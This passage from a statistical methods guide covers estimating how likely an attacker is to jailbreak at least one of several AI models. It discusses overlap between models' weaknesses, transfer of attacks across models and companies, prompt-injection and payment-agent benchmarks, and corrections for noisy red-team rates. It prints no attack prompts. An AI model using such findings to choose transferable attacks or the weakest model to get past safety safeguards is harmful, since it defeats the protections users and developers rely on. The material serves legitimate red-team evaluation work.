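The method still assumes that the models are independent on any one goal. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) provide some support for this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They measured how often 72 language models were right or wrong together on about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. When they allowed only for each model's ability, the models seemed strongly correlated. When they also allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

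Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that the models have little in common. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, because any weakness they shared made a question look hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. This is a serious problem for explaining why models fail together, but much less so for estimating the attacker's chance. Whether a goal is easy by nature or because all the models share a flaw, its rates will be high on every model, and the goal-by-goal calculation will account for this.

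The calculation can miss dependence that comes from the attacker. Someone who sends the same jailbreak to three models may succeed on all of them or on none, even for a single goal. The analyst can allow for this by finding the lowest and highest possible chance of success on at least one model for each goal, then averaging each across the goals. In the example with ten goals, this gives a range of 22% to 32%. Applying the same limits to the models' average rates gives 22% to 66%, so working goal by goal removes most of the uncertainty without any assumption about dependence.

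This requires a rate for every goal on every model. The analyst should estimate these rates from a fitted curve, as when extending rates to many attempts.

If success means getting one model to answer most of the goals, as in the definition for A, B, C and D, the analyst should instead combine results by candidate jailbreak. In the invented test of 400 candidates, seven were universal on D and two on C. If both of C's candidates are among D's seven, only seven candidates work on either model, and an attacker who tries 20 has about a 30% chance of finding one. If C's two are different from D's seven, nine candidates work on at least one model, and the chance is about 37%. The analyst needs the red team's records to tell which case holds, because the two published rates are the same in both.

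### Why extreme-value theory is a poor fit

Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many draws from the same source. It worked fairly well for forecasting the best of thousands of requests to one model, but it doesn't suit finding the weakest of A, B, C and D, because these are four products whose developers had different budgets and policies. D's p_i is 30% because of what one company did or failed to do, and nobody could have predicted it by fitting a curve to the other three rates of 1%, 2% and 10%.

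The analyst also doesn't need to forecast the largest p_i, because it is already on the list. The analyst does need to know how often successes on the other models fall outside D's cases, but a distribution of maximum values doesn't contain that information. The theory could be more useful when the red team can test only some of a large collection of similar systems, such as hundreds of modified copies of one open-weight model.

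### The whole procedure

Bhardwaj and colleagues rank the evidence for a combined figure in three tiers. A direct count of the combined outcome comes first, then limits calculated from measured overlaps, and a fitted model of dependence comes last. The same order works for red-team results:

1. **Define the estimate.** State the attacker, the budget, the date, the reachable models and what counts as success. If the attacker can run a downloadable model that meets the capability threshold, the answer is close to 100% and there is no need to go further.
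2. **Make the rates comparable.** Apply one standard of success to every model's responses and correct for the judge's mistakes. If a model's rate is unusable, keep the model and give it a range.
3. **Extend each rate to the attacker's budget.** This gives the p_i. Keep the results for each goal or candidate jailbreak, because later steps need them.
4. **Calculate the simple limits.** These are the largest p_i and the sum of all the p_i, capped at 100%. If the decision would be the same at both ends, report the range and stop. For the four models it is 30% to 43%.
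5. **Count directly if possible.** If the red team ran the same attacks on every model, make a table with one row per attack and one column per model, and find the share of rows with at least one success. Each row must represent everything the attacker could do within the budget. If the rows are single candidates, calculate the chance that at least one of the attacker's candidates works somewhere.
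6. **Otherwise, combine goal by goal.** Use this step if success means one answered request and there are rates for each goal on each model. Calculate the lowest, independent and highest figures for each goal, then average each of the three over all the goals.
7. **Use any measured overlaps.** Start with the weakest models, since their overlap can change the answer most. An 8% overlap between C and D narrows the four-model range to 32% to 35%.
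8. **Choose a central estimate within the range that remains.** Use a common-cause model for shared components, a Beta-binomial for many similar models, and a copula or a split into strong and weak attacks for models with unequal rates. Try at least two of these. If they disagree as much as 32% and 56%, report both figures.
9. **Report the range, the central estimate and the assumption behind it.** Give the independence figure as well, labelled as such, so that readers can see how much the assumption about dependence changed the result.

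## Measuring whether models share weaknesses

The 8% overlap between models C and D is an invented figure. To measure a real overlap, a red team runs the same attacks on both models and records every result. With 1,000 attacks that each use the attacker's full budget, the invented rates would give these counts:

| | Worked on D | Failed on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worked on C** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
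| **Failed on C** | 220 | 680 | 900 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If the models were independent, only 30 attacks would work on both. The table also gives two transfer rates: 80% of the attacks that work on C also work on D, but only 27% of those that work on D also work on C. Both rates are based on the same 80 attacks that work on both models, so a transfer rate is weak evidence of dependence unless the reader also knows how often attacks work on each model.

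Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that links the overlap to the correlation ρ between two yes-or-no results:

chance of success on both = p_C × p_D + ρ × √(p_C × (1 − p_C) × p_D × (1 − p_D))

For C and D, ρ is (0.08 − 0.03) / 0.137, or about 0.36. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the formula for several safeguards around one model, where the attacker has to beat all of them. The formula works equally well when the attacker needs to beat only one of two models.

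The red team has to keep the attacks that failed on both models in its data. If it dropped those 680 attacks, C's success rate would appear to be 31% and D's 94%, and the correlation would change from 0.36 to −0.38. Collections of "known jailbreaks" have this problem, because people add an attack to them only after it has worked somewhere.

"The same attack" can also mean two things. A red team might send identical inputs to both models, which suits an attacker who copies jailbreaks from a forum. Or it might pursue the same goal on both with a jailbreak developed separately for each, which suits an attacker who adapts to each model. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that the results can differ completely, because two models might both comply on every goal, but only in response to inputs that the other would refuse.

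### Correcting a correlation for noise

A red team that collects several responses per goal from two models can calculate the attack success rate for each goal on each model, then correlate the two lists of rates. Chance variation in the responses makes this correlation too low. Even two identical models wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because each measured rate would be a little above or below the true rate.

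The effect is large in small tests. If the true rates follow a Beta distribution, the expected correlation between two identical models with n responses per goal is about n / (n + α + β). With α at 0.5 and β at 4.5, which gives an average success rate of 10%, the results are:

| Responses per goal | Expected correlation between identical models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

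With five responses per goal, two copies of the same model could show a correlation of 0.5, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the models were only moderately alike.

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the usual correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A's rates × reliability of B's rates)

The reliability of a model's results is the correlation they would have with results from a repeat of the same test. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, estimate it by splitting each model's responses into two halves and correlating the halves. Each half has only half the data, so they scale the correlation, h, up to 2h / (1 + h) to get the reliability of the full set. For example, an h of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75. If both models have that reliability and the observed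 correlation between them is also 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8.

The correction helps in judging how alike two models are, but it isn't needed to estimate their overlap. Independent sampling noise widens the spread of each model's measured rates, which lowers the correlation, but it doesn't change the average product of the two rates. The analyst can therefore multiply the two rates for each goal and average the products to estimate how often single attempts on each model would both succeed. Mistakes that the judge makes on both models inflate the overlap, and more sampling doesn't remove them.

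Splitting the responses also misses the randomness of the attack, since a red team may find a jailbreak in one search and miss it in the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this by running one automated attack three times on the same small open model, with 100 goals and no added safeguards. Results from the runs correlated at 0.62 on average. The judge's verdicts on identical responses correlated at 0.93, so the judge accounted for little of the disagreement.

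Alotaibi and Ahmed then put seven safeguards on the model, one at a time, and attacked each version. Among the six weaker safeguards, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard agreed about as well, so the test couldn't show that any pair of safeguards failed together more than those two runs did. A red team comparing models should therefore attack each one at least twice, with separate random choices each time. An earlier version of the study reused the same random choices for different safeguards, which made some searches repeat one another and look falsely alike.

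A hundred goals is also a small sample. The 95% interval around a correlation was typically 0.34 wide, so when the measured correlation is 0.6, the true one could easily be 0.45 or 0.75.

### Models trained in the same way

Chang, Kuo and colleagues asked whether a company that trained the same model twice would get the same weaknesses. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A random seed sets the model's starting values and the order of its training text.

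The team used 25 collections of pretraining data. For each one, they took three models that differed only in their pretraining seed, then gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. That produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge recorded how often the model did not refuse. For every pair of models, the team correlated these rates across the prompts and corrected for noise.

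| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that almost always worked on one model and also did on the other | Leads of 10–20 points between two jailbreak templates that reversed on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, with a new pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

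A new seed made far more difference than new data. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 data collections, and the drop from a new seed also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. Even when the team repeated one pretraining run from its original seed on their own hardware, the new models correlated with the original's at about 0.84, close to the figure for a different seed. Tiny differences in the order of calculations had added up during training.

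Part of the prompt set combined harmful requests with 91 reusable templates. The most practical result for a red team is that the template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after new post-training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Models' weaknesses were distinctive enough to match all 75 pretraining runs correctly, and 50 random prompts were enough to do so 98% of the time.

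The paper's title stresses these differences, but much that an attacker could use also carried over between models. The team took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. The prompts worked 93% as often on a model with the same data and a new seed, and 92% as often on a model with different data. The best template may change, but the old one will usually still work. Models with no pretraining in common had a correlation of about 0.8, which is high.

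The 0.779 figure is partly a result of the study's design, because every model had the same architecture and nearly all had the same safety training. Models from rival companies share neither, so the figure does not apply to them. The study is better evidence about products built on one base model. At a correlation of 0.984, such products give an attacker little more opportunity than a single model would, unless their safeguards differ.

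The judge often misclassified refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, while a check against human labels suggested 28%. Such errors could make two nearly identical models look more alike than they are, so two team members labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote which. With their labels, the gap between the same run and a new run persisted but was smaller, at 0.16 instead of 0.20 before noise correction.

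### Predicting which models will share attacks

Running every attack on every pair of models takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which pairs are likely to fail on the same attacks. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested two predictors on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 types of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model.

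The first predictor was an input's strength on one model, measured as the judge's average score for that model's ten responses to it. The input counted as a success on the second model if at least one of that model's ten responses scored half marks or more. The second predictor was how similarly the two models represent harmless text. Angell, Brinkmann and He put 10,000 ordinary prompts through each model and, for each prompt, found the 100 others closest to it in the model's internal representation. Two models are similar if most of these neighbours are the same in both.

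Across 380 pairs of models, the more similar two models were, the better an input's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many attacks, so a low similarity score doesn't show that two models are independent. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

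They also tested the effect of making models more alike. In three pairs, they trained the first model on the second's answers to harmless prompts, using none of the second's harmful answers. Similarity rose each time, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and attacks that were strong on the first model then worked better on the second. Many companies train models on the output of a few leading ones, so models with different owners can come to share weaknesses without anyone copying a safeguard.

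This measure of similarity requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial systems. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used only written responses. They measured how well the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together, after removing the effects of length and which characters each model used. Pairs of models whose responses had less structure in common were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten sets of exam-type questions. The average rank correlation was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. Nobody has shown that this relationship holds for jailbreaks.

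Tieman and Markou's statistical method is useful for any comparison of many models. Thirty-eight models make 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects 37 results. Treating the pairs as independent would make the margin of error far too small. Tieman and Markou instead draw random samples of models, recalculate the result for each sample, and use the spread of these results as the margin of error.

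### How many attacks it takes to break a group of models

Pairwise correlations give little information about the group as a whole. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a single number for the group, called Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). It is the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. For a group of eight models and a chosen share of 100%, SAR is 1/8 if one attack breaks them all and 1 if every model needs its own attack.

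One experiment measured how SAR changed when the models in a group learned from the same teachers. For each harmful request, it estimated the number of attacks needed to break every model in a group, before and after the models were trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's output | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's output |
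|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Fewer attacks were enough after each round, which fits the finding by Angell, Brinkmann and He that training on a shared source spreads weaknesses. But the first teacher had the larger effect on the group of eight models, and the second on the group of six. The attack counts are upper estimates because the search might have missed a smaller set.

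Some of the fall could have come from individual models getting weaker. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues gave a request the maximum SAR of 1 when no set of attacks broke the required share of a group, so a single resistant model that became breakable would have lowered the average. In their separate test with ten small models, the SAR for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Shared training therefore seems to have done more than weaken each model separately.

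SAR measures how widely attacks spread across models, not the chance that at least one model fails. Suppose seven of eight models each need a different, very rare attack, and the eighth fails on any direct request. Any of the seven attacks also breaks the eighth model, so the SAR is 7/8, close to the best possible score of 1, but an attacker who needs to break only one model always succeeds. If instead a single attack breaks all eight models but would take a specialist ten years to find, the SAR is 1/8, even though most attackers will fail on all eight.

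Lowering the share of models the attacker must break doesn't help. If the attacker needs only one model out of eight, one attack is enough as long as any attack works on any model, so the SAR at that share is always 1/8, whatever the models are like. The measure is more useful to someone worried about many systems failing together, such as a government whose departments all use different chatbots.

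### Choosing a baseline for independence

Models can fail on the same goals simply because some goals are easy for an attacker to achieve. Whether that counts as a shared weakness depends on the baseline, which is how often the analyst would expect independent models to fail together. Jo and colleagues measured correlations between models on exam questions, and these mostly disappeared once the baseline accounted for question difficulty.

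A flexible enough baseline can provably explain away any dependence between models. Four models, for example, have 16 possible patterns of success and failure on a question. An analyst could treat each pattern as its own type of question, on which every model is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Each model's result would then never vary within a type, so no correlation would remain. As Jo and colleagues made their baseline more flexible by allowing for several kinds of ability, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero.

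Shared weaknesses can still be real. In a second set of 451 mostly open-weight models, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor the models' strengths in different subjects explained. The clusters matched the models' developers and families, which suggests that shared origins had made the models alike. Jo and colleagues advise analysts to choose a baseline for a stated reason, check whether the result survives other reasonable baselines, and investigate if it doesn't.

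Difficulty matters just as much for attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of safeguards, the average correlation between pairs of safeguards, again excluding the strongest, was 0.585. It fell 71%, to 0.171, when they adjusted for how easily attacks on each goal succeeded against the unprotected model.

### Which correlation belongs in the estimate

A researcher who wants to know why models fail together can argue about baselines indefinitely. The choice is simpler for someone estimating an attacker's chance of success, because the rest of the calculation settles it. For two models, the chance of success on both has three parts:

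chance of both = (product of the average rates) + (covariance of the rates across goals) + (average covariance within a goal)

Covariance is the chance of two things happening together minus what that chance would be if they were independent. Across goals, the covariance between success on two models is positive when the same goals are easy on both. Within a single goal, it is positive when attackers who succeed on one model also tend to succeed on the other, perhaps because they have a better jailbreak.

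A calculation that starts from average success rates should use the total correlation, without adjusting for difficulty, because it has to include both the covariance within goals and the covariance that comes from some goals being harder than others. A goal-by-goal calculation already accounts for difficulty by using each goal's own rates, so it needs only the correlation within a goal.

Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of answering the same two goals out of ten and a 5% chance of answering each of the other eight, and their outcomes on any one goal are independent. Each model's average success rate for the attacker is 22%. The overall correlation between the models' outcomes is 0.67, entirely because some goals are harder than others. The attacker's average chance of succeeding on at least one model is 27.6%.

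| Calculation | Correlation used | Chance of success on at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| From average rates | Total, 0.67 | 27.6% |
| Goal by goal | Within a goal, 0 | 27.6% |
| From average rates | Within a goal, 0 | 39.2% |
| Goal by goal | Total, 0.67 | 23.8% |

The last two rows describe mistakes. In the third, the analyst removes the effect of difficulty from the correlation and then forgets to add it back. In the fourth, the analyst counts difficulty twice, which makes the risk look lower than it is.

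Chang, Kuo and colleagues report correlations of 0.811 and 0.779, but these describe rates across many prompts, so they are the wrong figures to apply within a single goal. Residual correlations like those of Jo and colleagues aren't quite right either, because they remove only the difficulty that all the models share. A goal-by-goal calculation also accounts for goals that are unusually easy on one particular pair of models.

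Measuring the correlation within a goal requires several people, or several independent runs of an attack, to try that goal on both models. Suppose ten red-teamers try one goal, and five succeed on both models while the other five fail on both. The success rate on each model is 50%, and so is the chance of success on at least one. If the results were independent, that chance would be 75%. With only one red-teamer per goal, the analyst could not separate the effect of skill from that of easy goals. In that case, giving the lowest and highest possible figures for each goal is safer than guessing.

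When success means achieving most of the goals on one model, the analyst combines results by candidate jailbreak instead. The analyst then doesn't need to account for difficulty separately, because it already affects whether each candidate passes the threshold.

### From small open models to commercial systems

The best-controlled studies used small models that anyone can download, mostly without the filters used in commercial products. Those filters can completely change which weaknesses models share. One of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. It blocked 96% of the prompts from their main automated attack on each of the two open models they tried. The rate was the same for both because the filter's result for a prompt doesn't depend on the model behind it.

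If two companies bought the same filter, it would miss the same inputs for both, however differently they had trained their models, and the common-cause model would fit. If each company builds its own filter, one may catch an attack that gets past the other, and the dependence could be much lower than between the models without filters. We can't tell from the correlations found in small models which case applies to a given pair of products.

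Testing each layer separately won't show whether the layers share weaknesses either, so the red team has to attack the complete products. In the test by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the screening model cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time. Whenever they had enough data to compare, the success rate estimated by combining results for separate safeguards was lower than the attack's actual rate against the whole set.

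Several newer studies have done so or come close. *APort Vault* (2026) covers AI agents that make payments, where a success is a transfer that the agent had no permission to make. The researchers ran every attack on all 14 models. Of 2,809 attacks at the middle levels of difficulty, 83 beat at least one model:

| Models beaten | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |
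| 6 or more | 0 |

*APort Vault* describes this as limited transfer, and most of the successful attacks failed on at least 12 of the 14 models. But the successes were still far from independent across models. The 83 successful attacks had 140 successes in total, an average of ten per model. If those successes had been independent, only about three attacks would have beaten two or more models, but 40 did. About 4.9% of all attacks tried would have beaten at least one model, compared with the 3.0% that did.

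If the 14 models were equally weak, these counts would imply an average correlation of about 0.08. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.8 from small models to judge how much less alike commercial systems are. The 0.08 describes single yes-or-no results, which are very noisy when successes are this rare, while the 0.8 describes rates from 20 responses with the noise removed. The two figures also concern different problems, unauthorised payments and harmful biological advice.

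The same benchmark shows how quickly dependence between models can rise when all the agents share a flaw in their setup. At the highest level, the agents' own instructions included an order to comply, which overrode the differences between the models. At that level, 386 of the 853 attacks made over several messages beat at least one model, and 13 beat thirteen models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people hid instructions in the material that AI agents read. The organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten well-defended models worked on many others, while those that had beaten weak models worked mostly on other weak ones. If the models were independent, how well an attack transferred wouldn't depend on which model it had beaten. The pattern suggests that some attacks are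 stronger than others on every model, as the Beta-binomial assumes. It also suggests that a well-defended model adds little to the chance of success somewhere, because an attacker who can beat it can probably beat a weaker one too. The organisers tested only attacks that had already succeeded, so the transfer rates are too high to use as ordinary success rates.

A strong attack can succeed on most models in a group. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran the same set of published attacks on ten models, and the strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time on as many as eight of them. In FAR.AI's test of commercial systems, Timm and colleagues found that some techniques worked broadly while others depended on the model and domain. They also compared random and handmade jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini, and the two sets ranked the weak points in almost the same order across ten combinations of model and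 domain (rank correlation 0.93). This correlation compares sets of attacks rather than models, but it means that low-effort random attacks can show where a system is weak before experts start work.

Models from one company don't necessarily share their weaknesses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared success rates for several families of attack. One family of single-message attacks succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The rate for Fable 5.1 was about 18 times the rate for Fable 5, so a newer version of a model doesn't necessarily inherit the older one's resistance.

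Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the best-defended systems, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a table of joint successes for those two models would contain only failures. Even better statistics can't produce a correlation from such a table, and entering zero would be a mistake. The analyst can still use the simple limits, which need no correlation. The overlaps between weaker systems matter most to the total, and they are much easier to measure because attacks on those systems succeed often enough to count.

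## Stating the uncertainty about the weakest model

The chance that an attacker succeeds on some model is at least as high as the chance on the weakest one, so an error in estimating the weakest model's rate affects the overall estimate. Analysts usually assume the weakest model is the one with the highest measured success rate. But picking the highest of several noisy rates introduces bias, even if the red team measured each rate without bias.

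### Why the highest measured rate is usually too high

In the twenty-model example, every p_i is 5%. Suppose a red team runs 100 independent attacks on each model, using the attacker's full budget for each attack. By luck, some models will show success rates of 3% and others 8%, and the highest of the twenty rates will average about 9.4%. An analyst who used the highest rate as the lower limit on the chance that the attacker succeeds on at least one model would report nearly twice the true limit of 5%. Adding the usual 95% interval isn't enough of a warning, because about a fifth of the time the interval around the highest rate lies entirely above 5%.

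Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on public rankings of AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and about 0.9 percentage points of that score was probably luck. The record score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

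The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks per model. With 1,000 attacks on each of the twenty models instead of 100, the highest rate would average about 6.3%. The bias also depends on how close the models' success rates are. In the four-model example, D (30%) would have a higher measured rate than C (10%) in practically every test of 100 attacks, so luck would almost never change which model came top.

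The upper limit, which is the sum of all the measured rates, doesn't have this bias because it includes the rates that came out too low by chance as well as those that came out too high. The independence formula doesn't have it either, if the tests on different models were independent. The winner's curse therefore raises the bottom of the range but not the top, which makes the range look narrower than it should.

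### Correcting the highest rate

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Valuing Winners* that the size of the error depends on which rate the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose attacks have a true success rate of 10% on model X and 12% on model Y, but the red team measures 15% for X and 11% for Y. As an estimate of X's rate, 15% is five points too high. As an estimate of the weakest model's rate, it is only three points too high, because the weakest model is actually Y. A company deciding whether to fix X needs X's rate, but the chance that an attacker succeeds on some model depends on the true rate for the weakest one.

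The simplest correction is to choose the weakest model with half of the attacks and measure its attack success rate with the other half. Lucky attacks in the first half then can't inflate the rate measured in the second. In the twenty-model example, the measured rate would average 5%, the correct value. The result is noisier because it uses only 50 attacks, but the analyst can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, a method called cross-fitting. Using half the data to choose the model also makes a wrong choice more likely, and the result then underestimates the weakest model's rate.

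The two halves should contain different goals if the estimate is meant to cover more than the goals on the list. If both halves use the same goals, a model that happens to be weak on them will look weak in both. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all similar questions. Estimating the latter requires a wider interval, because another set of questions would have given a different result.

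Xu and colleagues correct the top score without splitting the data. They draw many smaller random sets of tasks, rank the models again on each, and measure how far the winner's score on the small set exceeds the same model's score on the full set. They then scale the average excess to the size of the full test and subtract it from the top score. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method works even when models tend to fail on the same tasks. On 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

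#### Shrinking the rates towards the group

A hierarchical model treats the models' true rates as members of a group and estimates how widely they vary. It then pulls each measured rate towards the group's average:

adjusted rate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + variance due to luck)

With 100 attacks per model and a true rate of 5%, luck alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the twenty measured rates vary by only that much, the true rates probably hardly differ, so w is close to zero and every adjusted rate is close to 5%. If the measured rates' standard deviation is twice as large, luck accounts for only a quarter of the variance and w is 0.75. A measured rate of 15% would then be adjusted to 12.5%.

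*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. The software can handle several layers at once, such as goals within domains, and gives usable estimates from fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Medical researchers used this approach earlier. In simulations of drug trials, *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues* (2012) found that estimates adjusted in this way had almost no bias, even after the analyst picked the largest one.

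Berman and colleagues warn that if one model is far weaker than the rest, the adjustment can pull its estimated rate too low. They also warn that a handful of options is too few to estimate the spread well. Both warnings apply to models A, B, C and D.

#### An interval for the maximum

The analyst can also give an interval for the highest true rate, whichever model it belongs to, without adjusting the measured rates. For twenty models, the analyst gives each a 99.75% interval, so that the chance that any interval misses its true rate is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. The highest true rate then lies between the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit, with at least 95% confidence. If nine of 100 attacks on the top model succeeded, the range would be about 3% to 21%, compared with 4% to 16% for an ordinary 95% interval.

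This holds however the results depend on each other, but the interval is wider than necessary when most of the models clearly aren't the weakest. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) allocates nearly all of the 5% to models that could plausibly be the weakest. When one model's result is far above the rest, as D's is, the paper's interval is close to the ordinary one. When several results are close, the interval extends further down than up, because the highest result is probably too high.

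No correction is best in every case. In simulated experiments by Berman and colleagues, mostly with two options, cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were about equally good, but the uncorrected figure was best when they differed greatly. The ranking of methods by bias barely changed for yes-or-no outcomes, which are what red teams record.

### Attackers who are better than the red team

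Measured rates can also be too low. A red team may have less time, less skill or fewer kinds of attack than a determined attacker. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a set of defences with attack success rates near zero on fixed tests but above 90% against attackers who adapted to the defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

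The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, describes an automated attack program called Shade. Shade rarely succeeded on any single attempt at cyber misuse or influence operations, but it found a working attack in most scenarios if it kept searching. In biology and chemistry, it found one in fewer than half of the scenarios. A red team with time for only a few attempts per scenario would have reported much lower figures in every domain.

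The winner's curse tends to be the larger error when a red team runs a few tests on each of many similar models and is about as capable as the attacker. Weak red-teaming tends to matter more when there are few models, many tests, or one model that is clearly the weakest. The two errors are unrelated, so an analyst can't assume that they cancel. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success on each of twenty models, but a less skilled red team has only a 5% chance. With 100 attacks per model, the highest measured rate averages 9.4%, close to the attacker's 10%. With 1,000 attacks per model, it averages 6.3%. More testing makes the estimate worse here because it reduces the overestimate from the winner's curse, which had offset most of the underestimate from weak red-teaming.

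A weak red team also understates all four success rates at once, whereas unrelated errors would probably partly cancel, limiting the error in the combined figure. If the attacker's candidate jailbreaks are twice as likely to work as the red team's, D's p_i rises from 30% to about 51% and C's from 10% to 19%, and the independence figure for all four models rises from 38.9% to about 63%. Combining separate margins of error for each model as if they were unrelated would make a change that large look almost impossible.

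### When the red team finds nothing

If a red team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 5%. The limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 300 failures, it is about 1%.

At a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once, so the test barely limits this attacker's chance of success. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, the red team would need about 28,400 failures in a row.

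The limit on the attacker's overall chance depends only on how many attempts the attacker makes for each one the red team made:

| Attacker's attempts as a share of the red team's | 95% upper limit on the attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 100% | 95% |

A clean test is therefore strong evidence only if the red team tried much harder than the attacker will.

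For a reusable jailbreak, each candidate counts as one attempt, however many goals the red team tries it on. Testing 400 candidates on 72 goals produces 28,800 responses but only 400 attempts. If all 400 fail on A and B, as is likely, the upper limit on p_i is 14% for each, because the stated attacker tries 20 candidates, 5% as many as the red team. The true values are 1% and 2%, so even 400 failures give only a loose upper limit for a strong model.

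Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same argument to attackers who adapt. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. A second attempt means starting over with a different person or a new random seed. Counting the hundred messages separately makes the evidence look up to a hundred times stronger than it is.

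Similar attempts also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If each group of m attempts uses variations of one template, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, Kaur divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 30 templates, ten variations of each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 attempts provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model for the final figure.

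These limits apply only to the kinds of attack that the red team tried. A thousand failed single-message attacks set no limit on an attacker's chance of success in a long conversation, unless the analyst has a separate reason to think that the two kinds of attack are equally hard.

A red team's failure to break a model is more informative if the team has shown that it can succeed. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would be a test on a model that the analyst knows the attacker could break. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a jailbreak within the attacker's reach. If the red team finds such jailbreaks 90% of the time when they exist, and finds none here, that chance falls to 9%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

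A developer can learn more than an outsider from a test in which every attempt fails, because the developer can use the model's output probabilities to calculate each request's tiny chance of success. The extreme-value forecasts by Jones and colleagues mostly start from such probabilities, so they work even when no attempt has succeeded.

### Untested models, new versions and patches

Companies may release new models or change old ones before a red team finishes testing. For an untested model, the analyst can use a prior, a distribution based on similar models that describes how likely each attack success rate seemed before any test.

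In the four-model example, the red team ran 1,600 tests, each of one candidate on one model, and found nine universal jailbreaks, a rate of 0.56%. A simple prior for a fifth model, E, is a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 99.5, which has a mean of 0.5% per candidate and as much weight as 100 tests. Under this prior, an attacker with 20 candidates would have an average chance of about 9% of succeeding on E. If the red team then tested 400 candidates on E and found no universal jailbreaks, that chance would fall to about 2%.

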